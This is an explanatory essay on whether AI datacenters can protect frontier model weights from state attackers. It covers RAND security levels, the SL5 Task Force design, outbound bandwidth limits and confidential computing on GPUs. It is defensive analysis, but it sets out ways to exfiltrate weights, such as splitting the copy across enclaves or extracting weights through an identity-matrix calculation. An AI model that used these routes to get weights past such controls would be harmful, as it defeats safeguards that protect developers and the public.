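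Shared code also means that failures aren't independent. Suppose the 200 kinds fall into 20 groups of ten, and the kinds in each group share flaws and so fail together. If each group has a 1 percent chance of failing, P drops from 87 percent to 18 percent, because the attacker has only 20 separate chances.

This is only partly reassuring, because P measures the chance of a break but not its severity. Shared code gives an attacker fewer chances, but each one can affect more machines. For example, one flaw in a management controller's firmware could affect all 25,000 compute trays at a site with 100,000 GPUs.

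For design flaws, n must count the kinds of firmware at such a site, not the million copies. Setting n to a million would wrongly make a break look almost certain, even with a yearly chance of only one in 100,000 per copy.

Attackers also can't reach many of the flaws. If only 20 of the 200 kinds are exposed, and each has a 1 percent chance of a break, P is again 18 percent. But an attacker who breaks into one part can often reach others that weren't exposed before.

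Finally, the formula is right only if one break is enough, and often it isn't. An attacker who takes over a management controller may still need to get altered boot firmware past the root-of-trust chip. People who think a datacenter can be made secure enough rely heavily on such layers of defense.

The series model shows that a site with hundreds of separate single points of failure needs every one of them to be extremely reliable. It can't be used to determine how many single points of failure a real site has, or how reliable they are.

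### Counting flaws by lines of code

People often make a similar argument from the size of the software. If a program has L lines and d exploitable flaws per thousand lines, we should expect it to have d × L / 1,000 exploitable flaws.

If a server needs one tenth of Linux, that code plus the public boot firmware code, NVIDIA's open kernel modules, Kubernetes and PyTorch comes to about 8 million lines, based on the rough counts given earlier. The flaw densities below are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic, not measurements.

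| Assumed density | Expected flaws in 8 million lines | Expected flaws in seL4 (about 10,000 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 lines | 80 | 0.1 |
| 1 per million lines | 8 | 0.01 |
| 1 per 10 million lines | 0.8 | 0.001 |

The densities differ by a factor of 100, but if flaws occur independently, even the lowest makes at least one flaw more likely than not in the larger body of code, which has 8 million lines. A 95 percent chance of no flaws would require a density of about one per 160 million lines. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could make all 8 million lines flawless.

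A measured bug density would be better than an assumed one, but hard to apply here. Counts of bugs per thousand lines normally include all kinds of errors, most of which are useless to an attacker. They also omit undiscovered bugs, which matter most when defending against a state. Old code that millions of people use may have far fewer flaws per line than a new driver. Line counts can also make a program look safer than it is, since deleting its safety checks makes it shorter.

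A datacenter can also have eight flaws and never suffer a break-in, if nobody ever finds them. The yearly risk depends on how quickly attackers find flaws they can reach, compared with how quickly defenders find and fix them, and line counts don't measure either speed.

### What Anthropic says about state attackers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from AI. The third version, from February 2026, started an argument over whether the company had given up on protecting its model weights from states, but Anthropic's wording is narrower than that.

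The older versions tied each level of AI capability to a set of safeguards. The ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal the weights. It explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until May 2025, when Anthropic broadened this exclusion to sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The higher levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, remained mostly undefined. But according to Karnofsky, people generally understood that they would require protection from state-backed programs, and many thought Anthropic had promised to pause development if it couldn't provide this.

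Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the industry recommendations, once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a developer should make a strong argument that stolen weights won't make anyone, including groups backed by "top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that this would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

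A developer with SL4 security could still lose its weights to a state that made the theft one of its highest priorities, a threat that RAND left to SL5. But Anthropic writes that the requirement should depend on the strongest plausible attackers who aren't part of a credible industry-wide safety regime, so it may want more than SL4 in some cases.

Anthropic's own plan is much less definite. The company promises "moonshot R&D for security", ambitious and perhaps unconventional research into stopping the best-resourced attackers. It says it can't commit alone to meeting the industry recommendations, but it promises to delay development in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has the same wording on top-tier states and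 SL4. It adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations.

Anthropic recorded in April 2026 that it had launched the moonshot research projects. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) explains that it may at some point become a target of "the world's best-resourced attackers". As of May, its goals included September target dates for this work.

Anthropic came closest to the infeasibility view in the post announcing the change, though its claim was about what one company can do alone. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the stronger safeguards in its old policy "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Its example was SL5, and it cited RAND's statement that this level is currently not possible and would probably need help from the national security community.

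Some critics in the forum discussion felt vindicated by the policy change. For years they had told Anthropic employees that the company couldn't protect its weights from states without drastic measures, and that it would eventually change the policy instead. They were right that the policy would change, but this is weak evidence that nobody could protect weights from states, because a company may drop a promise that costs too much to keep.

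### Three claims that are easy to confuse

In its weakest sense, "cannot be fully hardened" means that no system is perfectly secure. Almost everyone accepts this, and it applies equally to banks, weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, which still protect some secrets for long periods. But it is not very useful to datacenter operators, who need to know how likely a theft is and how much they can reduce that likelihood.

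A much stronger claim is that an AI datacenter cannot resist the most capable states, whatever its owner does. The forum participant who rejected the 80 percent target came close to saying this. RAND's position was more limited. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on an interview with two of the RAND study's authors, quotes the study as finding that it is "currently not feasible" to protect models that interact with the internet from the most capable attackers. It also reports that some of the necessary measures could take five years, including completely isolated networks and hardware that can use the weights without ever releasing them in readable form. A measure that takes five years is not impossible, though nobody can be sure that it will work.

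The evidence for this stronger claim is mostly expert judgment, supported by a history of break-ins at places less well protected than SL5 would require. The series model and the flaw counts make the claim plausible, but they depend on numbers nobody has. It seems reasonable to doubt that a datacenter built in today's usual way would survive a top-priority state operation. It is much harder to be confident about one designed from the start to resist such an operation, because there is so little experience with such designs.

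Karnofsky's concern is instead the pace of AI development. He writes that Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant AI capabilities within two years. He sees no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed programs by then unless Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or put security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. The company might, for example, have to offer its models only in very limited settings. He thinks neither would be a good idea for Anthropic alone, since some competitors would see its slowdown as an opportunity.

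The two time estimates fit his claim quite well. If some measures take five years and the capabilities arrive in two, a company that doesn't slow down will have the dangerous model before it has the protection. Both numbers are rough, and the five-year estimate dates from 2024, so a company that started then would already be a few years into the work.

The US government has used Anthropic's Claude models to process classified information, which suggests that a well-protected site can run a modern model. Forum commenters replied that copies of the same weights are also stored in datacenters that serve ordinary customers over the internet, so a thief can choose the easier site. The objection is mainly about the cost of moving every copy to well-protected sites, which would mean giving up most of the company's customers or, in one commenter's estimate, halting frontier training for months or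 even years.

Karnofsky has seen the trade-offs from inside a frontier company, so his view deserves a lot of weight. But he was also defending a decision to drop a demanding promise, and he gives no budget or schedule that an outsider could check. He argues that nobody can be confident enough in a sprint for security to promise in advance that it will succeed, though he doesn't claim to know that it would fail.

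He also questions whether the weights should come first, because he thinks Anthropic's focus on them may have drawn effort away from many small, dull improvements that would help against a wider range of attacks. One of Ladish and Heim's commenters went further, arguing that state hacking isn't especially relevant because little important AI research spreads through espionage. If that is right, a company has less reason to accept a long delay to protect the weights, though the commenter agreed that nobody should leak a misaligned AI.

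Costly safeguards can also affect how a company judges its own models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) notes that under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher capability level, because doing so would have triggered very expensive measures or a pause. Karnofsky describes feeling this pressure, but doesn't think it led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

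Whether the expense and delay of securing these datacenters are acceptable depends on policies that can change. A government could pay for the protected sites or require every developer to use them. Under such a requirement, a company would lose less by slowing down because its competitors would have to meet the same security standard. These measures would not remove flaws from the firmware, but they would give defenders more time and money to look for them.

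## The view that it can be made secure enough with a large effort

People who hold this view mostly accept that a datacenter's software and firmware will always have flaws. They want to protect only the complete file of weights, using barriers that still work after an attacker has taken over many of the trusted parts behind them. They expect this to take years and to need a lot of government help.

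The view goes back to the 2024 RAND study. Anthropic cited that study for its statement that SL5 is currently not possible, but RAND also listed what an SL5 system would need. The list includes a completely isolated network for stored weights, formal verification of key hardware, and suppliers limited to the company itself or extremely reliable outsiders. It leaves out measures that require novel research or might turn out to be infeasible. RAND was more hesitant about protecting models in production and called for more research on how to do it.

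### Who would build it, and by when

Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, turned it into a proposal for the US government in 2025. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* argues that companies won't do enough by themselves, because they bear only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages a model, and a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. It proposes a national program, coordinated from the White House over two to three years, covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and security operations.

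Agencies that already do similar work would do much of this. The National Security Agency (NSA) would help audit the code that AI companies use, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software or prove it correct. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them with insider credentials and zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about).

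The Defense or Energy Department would begin with small pilot sites that run finished models but don't do the main training. These sites could also take in a model whose developer discovers only after training that it is dangerous. Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories. Nevo gives no completion date for the full-scale sites. His near-term goal is "optionality", which means having the tools ready in case the country decides it needs them. He points out that having the tools doesn't in itself slow AI down, though using them might.

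The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025 inside the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, has begun to write the specifications. In a talk that May, its co-lead Thiergart (*Security*, 2025) estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2. She thought SL5, unlike the lower levels, would require industry and government to build a solution together, and that the work was "probably about three years late".

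Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published version 0.1 of the Task Force's standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March 2026. They aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, so that a company could put it into effect within six months of deciding to. They concentrate on what takes longest to arrange, such as buildings and chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed but don't necessarily endorse all of it. On the project's web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology is less hopeful. It forecasts that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive only after AI can automate AI research, which is the stage the standard is mainly meant for.

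RAND has become more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. In August 2026, it wrote that such SL5 sites "can be built today with proven technologies", including data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. The sites would have limited connections and fixed software, and RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. But RAND also recommended starting work on detailed designs and prototypes, so its claim is based on a design rather than experience with a working site.

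### Why the weights are a good target

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave the most direct reply to the pessimists in an essay written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He calls them "security doomers", his term for people who think that nobody can protect AI systems from capable states, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage concedes a lot to the security doomers, including that attackers need only one way in. He accepts that no company can adopt a measure that halves its speed, because none is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He also accepts that requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many non-citizens whom the companies can't do without. He gives up on protecting most research ideas because they leak too easily.

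He thinks the weights are different because the file is huge and hardly anyone needs to handle it. Customers, and even most researchers, only need to send the model a question and get an answer. A datacenter could therefore let answers out while putting "speed limits" on its cables that make it very hard to get the file out. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on consultations with 21 experts. It makes the same argument and calls weights "uniquely defensible" because of their size.

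Letting data leave only through a narrow exit answers part of the argument from the size of the trusted base. In the series model, an attacker who breaks any one part succeeds. With a narrow exit, an attacker who takes over a GPU driver can read the weights but still has to get them out, so most of the million or so firmware entries inside the site don't have to be perfect to keep the weights inside.

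Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites, as examples of successful security. A stolen root key could be worth billions of dollars, yet thefts are rare even though the keys are in use. The comparison is encouraging but not very close, because a private key fits inside one small sealed device, while a frontier model fills the memory of many GPUs and a popular one runs in many places at once.

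Still, Brundage would accept imperfect security if stealing a model cost much more than training it again. He wants governments to help through research funding, tax credits for chip companies and their own purchasing. Nevo's test is more demanding. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, he said SL5 would be enough to protect a "Manhattan Project for AI" from a country such as China that was pursuing its own.

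### How the SL5 design works

The building is the outermost barrier in the Task Force's design. Thiergart and colleagues start from the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous enclosure with no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Wireless devices are banned.

The building is also shielded, because electronics give off faint signals from which an attacker outside may be able to recover data. Racks that process the weights of protected models get a second shield, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power, over a wide range of frequencies.

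These buildings house a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several sites, including offices where researchers work. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. If an attacker knows a flaw in one, the other still protects the traffic. The NSA has a similar "Rule of Two" for commercial equipment that carries classified data.

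Within this network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the systems that need to read the weights directly, such as those for training and inference. An enclave contains as little software as possible and blocks any program that isn't on an approved list. Developers have to test and cryptographically sign all code before it goes in, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. Most research happens outside the enclaves, where AI models can run experiments in confined machines using code that hasn't been through full human review.

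Data from outside first goes to a separate staging area, where automated tools screen it for content meant to corrupt or manipulate a model, and people review what the tools flag. The standard also sets requirements for the accelerator chips and has five tiers of staff vetting.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The barrier meant to hold when the others have failed is a limit, enforced in hardware, on how fast data can leave an enclave. An attacker who controls every server inside still can't raise it. For a file of S bytes and a limit of r bits per second, the time needed to copy the file out is

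t = 8S / r

The table applies this to one terabyte of weights, and to the same weights compressed to a quarter of the size.

| Outgoing limit | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes (compressed) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 23 days |

Fourfold compression is a reasonable assumption if the file stores each weight in 16 bits, because a thief could round each one to 4 bits, often with little loss of quality. A capable model of only 100 gigabytes would take about nine days to send out at the 1 Mbit/s limit, even without compression.

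The limit only delays a theft, and a longer delay requires a lower limit. For the theft of one terabyte to take two years, the target from the forum exchange, the limit would have to be about 127 kbit/s. For the compressed file it would be 32 kbit/s, enough for roughly 1,000 tokens of text a second (a token is a piece of a word, counted here as four bytes). Most companies would find that very restrictive.

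But these times assume that the thief uses the whole connection, which would crowd out legitimate traffic and probably attract attention. A thief who uses only a tenth of it to stay hidden needs ten times as long. The slow connection is also a good place to look for theft, because all the traffic on a 1 Mbit/s connection is easy to record. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that ordinary monitoring may be infeasible at the much higher data rates inside an AI cluster.

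Stolen weights also lose value over time. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months. At that pace, a thief who takes two years to copy a model gets one that a rival could by then train with an eighth of the original computing power. Delaying a theft by several months may therefore be worth a lot.

The speed limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk. A person who walks out with a terabyte in an hour moves data at an average of 2.2 Gbit/s, more than 2,000 times the lowest limit in the table. The Task Force's design requires companies to move disks, because any transfer too large for the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A thief would also need the encryption key, and operations on the weights need approval from two people. How well the speed limit protects the weights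 therefore depends on how well the company controls doors, disks and keys.

The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to fit around legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to that work. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. To keep the outputs small, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or summarizing results before they leave. They haven't yet said what the limit should be.

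### How independent layers multiply

One example of the series model gave an 18 percent chance of a break in a year. Suppose such a break defeats only one layer of defense, and the attacker also has to defeat a second layer that has the same chance of failing. If the layers are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 3 percent. With n such layers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.18^n.

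This calculation doesn't hold if the layers share a supplier. Suppose each layer still has an 18 percent chance of failing, but part of that risk is a 5 percent chance that an attacker steals the signing keys of a company that supplies every layer, which would break them all at once. The rest of each layer's risk is independent of the other layers.

| Layers | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with a 5% shared risk |
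|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 0.0001% | 5.0% |

The percentages are illustrative, but adding layers can't bring the total risk below the shared risk. After the second layer, a company in this position would gain more by finding another supplier than by adding six more layers.

Buying from different companies may not be enough either. RAND describes PixieFail, a set of flaws disclosed in January 2024 in the network code of a common open-source version of UEFI boot firmware. Many vendors had built on that code, so servers from different brands had the same flaws. Two encryption devices from different makers could also share a software library or chip. The standard requires different suppliers only for these devices. For other critical parts it calls for diversity "where feasible", and diversity is often not feasible for AI accelerators.

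The layers also face the same attacker. RAND notes that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is very different from defending against one with two, and that modest layering may not stop the better-equipped attacker. If an attacker who has broken one layer has a 50 percent chance of breaking the next, the chance of losing both is 9 percent instead of 3.

Layers protect better when they work in different ways. A flaw in a driver, for example, doesn't open a shielded wall or raise the limit set by a hardware limiter. But a layer only stops attacks that have to pass through it, and a bribed technician with a disk may bypass all the network barriers. RAND therefore says that strong protection against one category of attack can't make up for a gap in another.

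### What the design makes difficult

#### Serving customers

A company that sells access to a model has to connect it to the internet, which isn't allowed on an SL5 network. Thiergart asked in her talk whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The standard addresses this by starting with a company close to automating its own research, on the theory that its best models will then be worth more for internal work than for sale. The standard also covers only models above a capability threshold that the company chooses, so the company could keep selling weaker models from ordinary sites.

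Speed limits alone wouldn't prevent the theft of a popular model's weights. A service that sends out 10 million tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs 320 Mbit/s, and at that rate an attacker could copy out a terabyte of weights in about seven hours. The company could divide the service among 100 enclaves with a limit of 3.2 Mbit/s each, so that copying the weights out of any one of them would take 29 days. But an attacker who controlled all 100 could take a different hundredth of the file from each and still finish in seven hours. If the enclaves run the same software, one flaw might be enough to take over all of them.

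The SL5 approach is therefore much more convincing for a model that a company keeps to itself, or offers to a few users with modest needs, than for one with millions of customers. A company that sells its best model widely would have to accept weaker protection for the copies that serve its customers.

#### Training at several sites

The standard confines each enclave to one facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. This would be a problem for companies that train one model at several sites, because the sites have to exchange gradients, the corrections each site calculates for the weights. There are about as many gradients as weights, so for a one-terabyte model, even one uncompressed exchange a day needs about 93 Mbit/s. A thief could copy the whole model in a day at that rate, and ordinary training exchanges gradients far more often.

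Compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often would help. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of carrying the gradients between sites on disks once a day. They accept that their rules may make training across several sites infeasible. A company could avoid the problem by training at a single site, if it can find one with enough power and land for the whole run.

#### Preventing tampering

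The speed limit does not stop a saboteur, who only has to get something in, such as a few kilobytes of altered code or a document written to corrupt the model during training. Signed code and the staging area are meant to prevent this, but Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers.

In her talk, Thiergart argued that sabotage will matter more if Chinese companies catch up with American ones, since they would have less to gain from theft and more from slowing a rival down. She thought that gradual, hidden sabotage could be very hard to detect. The argument that the site can be secure enough is much weaker for integrity than for secrecy, because no equivalent of the speed limit protects against sabotage.

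The limit doesn't protect research know-how either, although the standard covers it, because at 1 Mbit/s someone can send out ten kilobytes of code in less than a tenth of a second. RAND thinks protecting this know-how from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, restrictions on travel and communication, and years of preparation.

### What the Task Force has not settled

Thiergart and colleagues list three main open questions. The first is whether companies can vet their staff well enough without access to government records and powers. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, which might require research breakthroughs. The third is whether long-distance links can be secured against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If the links can't be secured, large amounts of data will still have to be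 moved on disks.

The answers to some smaller questions could greatly change the cost of the design. The Task Force hasn't decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or how much shielding a rack needs. It also asks how much assurance a company provides when its own security chief certifies the site, as the draft allows. The government already has better options for some of the gaps, such as a class of NSA-certified encryption devices that only agencies and their contractors can get.

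So far the government's involvement has mostly been discussion. NIST (2026) put the SL5 standard on the agenda of a July workshop, alongside a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but this doesn't commit anyone to paying for a site.

Timing may be the hardest question, since some of the security features that the standard requires have to be built into the accelerators. These features take years to develop, and chip designers have to include them before a design goes to manufacturing. The Task Force doesn't know whether suitable chips will be available in time for its target of 2028 or 2029.

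## The view that the trusted base should be made smaller

Hardening makes a trusted part less likely to fail. Some security engineers would rather redesign the system so that it no longer relies on that part. Dino Dai Zovi wants defenders to prioritize such redesigns because AI may make flaws much easier to exploit. Ryan Hurst builds on Dai Zovi's argument in *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*.

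In the series model, the yearly chance of a break is roughly n × p when the chances are small, so an operator can halve it by removing half of the n parts or by halving each part's chance p of failing. Removing parts is easier to confirm, though. An operator can check that its software encrypts the weights before they reach the disks, but can't measure whether an audit has halved the chance of a flaw in the disks' firmware.

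The benefit of a smaller trusted base also depends on which parts are removed. If 200 kinds of firmware each have a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 18 percent, and cutting the number to 40 lowers it to 4 percent. But if one of the remaining 40 has a 10 percent chance of failing, the same cut only lowers the overall chance from 26 to 13 percent.

Hurst wants each service to do one job and to be small enough for one person to understand in a sitting. His worked example is a certificate authority, a service that issues digital identities. He splits it into three isolated parts, one to check requests, one to issue certificates and one to hold the signing key. The part that issues certificates repeats the check itself instead of relying on the first part's result. It also produces a fresh attestation for every certificate, because an attestation made at start-up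 only describes the machine at that moment.

A certificate authority's trusted base is much easier to shrink than that of a server running a frontier model, because the server needs large AI libraries and a lot of memory. But an AI datacenter also has some small components that protect its data, such as the service that releases decryption keys and the device that limits outgoing data, and Hurst's rules seem practical for those. For the servers that run models, the main way to shrink the trusted base is confidential computing.

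### How confidential computing works on a GPU

Confidential computing starts with a confidential virtual machine (VM). The processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the hypervisor and the host operating system never have. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with the H100, but has published only overviews of how it works. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the design together from patents, the open parts of the driver, and tests on an H100. The process goes roughly like this:

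1. The processor starts the VM and measures its software, meaning that it records a cryptographic fingerprint of what it loads. On the GPU, a small security processor starts first. Its permanent start-up code checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware that follows, and that firmware then checks the software for the GPU's main controller.
2. The GPU derives a key for signing reports. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret into fuses on each chip and issues a certificate for it. The GPU combines a fused secret with measurements of its firmware, so the signing key depends on both the chip and the code it runs.
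3. The driver inside the VM and the GPU agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The GPU also blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control settings.
4. The GPU produces an attestation report with 64 records of its firmware and settings, and signs it.
5. A program called the verifier, running inside the VM, checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks an NVIDIA service whether any are revoked. It then compares the report with the expected values, which NVIDIA also publishes. If everything matches, the VM can start using the GPU.
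6. A key service outside the machine releases the decryption key for the weights. In NVIDIA's reference design, as described by Hurst (2026), in *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth*, it does this only after attestation succeeds.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in its private memory, encrypts them again with a session key, and places them in ordinary memory that the GPU can reach. The GPU fetches them, checks for tampering, and decrypts them into its protected memory. A counter that changes with each message prevents an attacker from replaying old ones.

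The key service also needs the processor's own report on the VM. Otherwise, an attacker could start a VM with a fake verifier that approves any GPU.

Once loaded, the weights sit unencrypted in GPU memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) explains that a firewall protects this memory, though some descriptions of the technology call it encrypted. The design doesn't protect against attackers who cut open the chip package to probe the memory. It also doesn't protect availability, since whoever controls the host can always stop the job.

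Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by trying to read every control register on an H100 from the host. In normal mode, about 8 percent of some 4 million reads returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02 percent, but NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of these registers do. On the data paths they could inspect, most commands and data were encrypted. But the commands for erasing GPU memory were only signed, so an attacker on the host could read but not alter them, and some information about the other traffic was also exposed. They couldn't inspect the closed CUDA software that moves the weights, so outsiders have to rely on NVIDIA's assurances about that transfer, which is the most important one here.

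### What leaves the base and what stays

The table shows the effect on secrecy when a company runs its model on someone else's server. Microcode is the low-level code inside a processor that carries out the processor's instructions.

| Part | Without confidential computing | With confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Host operating system and hypervisor | In the base | Out, if the isolation holds |
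| Cloud administrators | In | Out for remote access, but not if they can tamper with the hardware |
| BMC | In | Mostly out, since it can't read protected memory |
| Job scheduler | In | Out, if the key service checks which program wants the key |
| Chip makers and their signing keys | In | In, and now they also vouch for each chip's identity |
| Processor microcode | In | In, joined by the firmware that isolates the VM |
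| GPU firmware | In | In |
| Guest operating system, GPU driver and AI libraries | In | In |
| Attestation services and expected values | Not used | Enter the base |
| Key service | In | In, with the added job of judging attestation reports |

A company that owns its datacenter can benefit too, because its administrators no longer have automatic access to the weights. To get them, an administrator would have to alter the approved VM, steal a key or attack the hardware. This only works if different people control the servers, the approved software and the key service, because an administrator who can approve a new VM image can approve one that copies the weights.

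Confidential computing hardly reduces the number of lines of code in the trusted base. A confidential VM still has a Linux kernel, boot firmware, a GPU driver and PyTorch. Its kernel can be smaller because a VM needs few hardware drivers, but of the 8 million lines estimated earlier, confidential computing clearly removes only Kubernetes, at about 1 million. It mainly removes people, management controllers, and the host's copies of this software from the base.

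A frontier model also needs many GPUs, and NVIDIA took longer to protect the links between them. Gu and colleagues report that when several H100s share a job, the NVLink traffic between them isn't encrypted. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts it. But Yin and Wang tested a Blackwell server with eight B300 GPUs and found that a customer still had to trust the host program that divides the GPUs among customers, and the routing tables it loads into the NVLink switches, because the customer couldn't verify either.

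NVIDIA describes its newer Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and that customers can check this cryptographically instead of relying on a contract with the cloud provider. This check can replace trust in the provider's software, but the customer then relies more heavily on NVIDIA. In the H100 and Blackwell servers described above, Intel or AMD makes the processor that isolates the VM. NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPU in Vera Rubin, so a mistake by NVIDIA or a stolen NVIDIA signing key could affect both.

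### Removing the host processor

In NVIDIA's design, the host processor must be trusted because the confidential VM handles the decrypted weights before the GPU does. A flaw in the processor's isolation can therefore expose the weights even if the GPU has no flaws.

*Ascend-CC* (2024) describes a system that treats the host processor as a possible attacker. The system is built on Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU). The NPU runs the encryption routines, and fixed memory rules prevent the host from accessing the model and its data. For secrecy, the trusted base therefore excludes the host processor's microcode, the host operating system and anything else that runs on the host, but it still includes Huawei's chip and its firmware. The developers tested the system on generative AI models and considered it practical, but it is a research prototype on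 one older chip.

RAND's list for SL5 goes further. It includes accelerators that never release the weights in readable form, and formal verification of key hardware, which means proving mathematically that the hardware works as specified. Such an accelerator would hold the decryption key itself and have no command for copying out the decrypted weights. Neither the guest's Linux kernel nor PyTorch could read the weights directly, so millions of lines of code could be removed from the trusted base.

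Even if the chip blocks direct copies, an attacker who can choose the calculation could still extract the weights. A neural network mostly multiplies its weights by incoming data, and the attacker could multiply them by an identity matrix instead, which returns them unchanged. The chip would therefore have to run only approved calculations, and the code for those would stay in the trusted base. That seems feasible for serving a finished model, but it is much harder for research, where people constantly try new calculations and often need to look at the weights.

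### Proving what remains

If the base is small enough, engineers can prove that it does what it should, as well as search it for flaws. The standard example is the seL4 kernel, which its developers proved correct in 2009. Gerwin Klein and the other developers reported that it had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. They wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then used a proof-checking program to show that the C code always does it. The proof rules out whole classes of flaws, such as a program writing past the end of its memory.

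Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Roughly 9 of those 20 went into tools and methods that others could reuse, leaving 11 for seL4 itself. The developers thought the proof for a second, similar kernel would take only about 6 person-years.

If the work grew in proportion to the code, proving the 8 million lines from the earlier estimate would take about 10,000 person-years at the first rate and 5,500 at the second. The true figure would probably be higher, because large programs have more interactions between their parts. Most of this code also lacks a precise specification to prove it against, and it changes every week. Unlike seL4, Linux and PyTorch were not designed to be provable.

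In 2009, the proof also assumed, among other things, a correct compiler (the program that turns C into machine code), correct assembly and start-up code, and hardware that works as documented. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The original proof covered only a single processor core, and it didn't cover devices that write directly to memory. That gap matters for an AI server, where GPUs and network cards do this constantly. A separate hardware unit can restrict which memory they reach, but then that unit and the code that configures it must be trusted.

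Replacing the guest's Linux kernel with seL4 would remove a lot of code from the trusted base, but someone would have to port NVIDIA's driver to it, and the driver and AI libraries would still handle the weights. A better first use for seL4 might be the key service or the program that controls what leaves the site.

### Trust in the vendors

The same few companies make the chips, sign the firmware and confirm that both are genuine. NVIDIA issues the certificates for its GPUs, reports which ones it has revoked, and publishes the expected measurements. Hurst points out that if a cloud provider both runs the protected machine and verifies its attestation, the customer still has to trust the provider. An independent verifier solves that problem, but it still relies on the chip makers' certificates.

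Open designs can make part of the trusted base easier to check. OpenTitan, which Google started with the nonprofit lowRISC, is a public design for a complete root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA began, is a smaller public design that chip makers can build into their own processors and accelerators. Anyone, including outside auditors, can read the code and circuits that sign the reports and perform the first checks, on which all later checks depend. Publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory built it, and the rest of the chip can still be closed.

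A verifier also needs to know which measurements are good. Hurst's *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* explains why this is difficult with the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a common security chip that records how a server started. An update to any one component changes the combined measurement. If servers of one model can have 3 firmware versions, 2 bootloaders, 4 kernels and 3 start-up file systems, that model has 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 valid combinations. Five such models have 360. Some machines also start their components in a varying order, which changes the measurement even when the software is the same.

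Verifiers can avoid part of this problem by examining the log of individual start-up events instead of the final value. But vendors keep the formats of some entries secret, and most firmware makers don't publish expected values. Hurst cites a survey in which 84 percent of IT leaders named checking attestation as their main difficulty with confidential computing.

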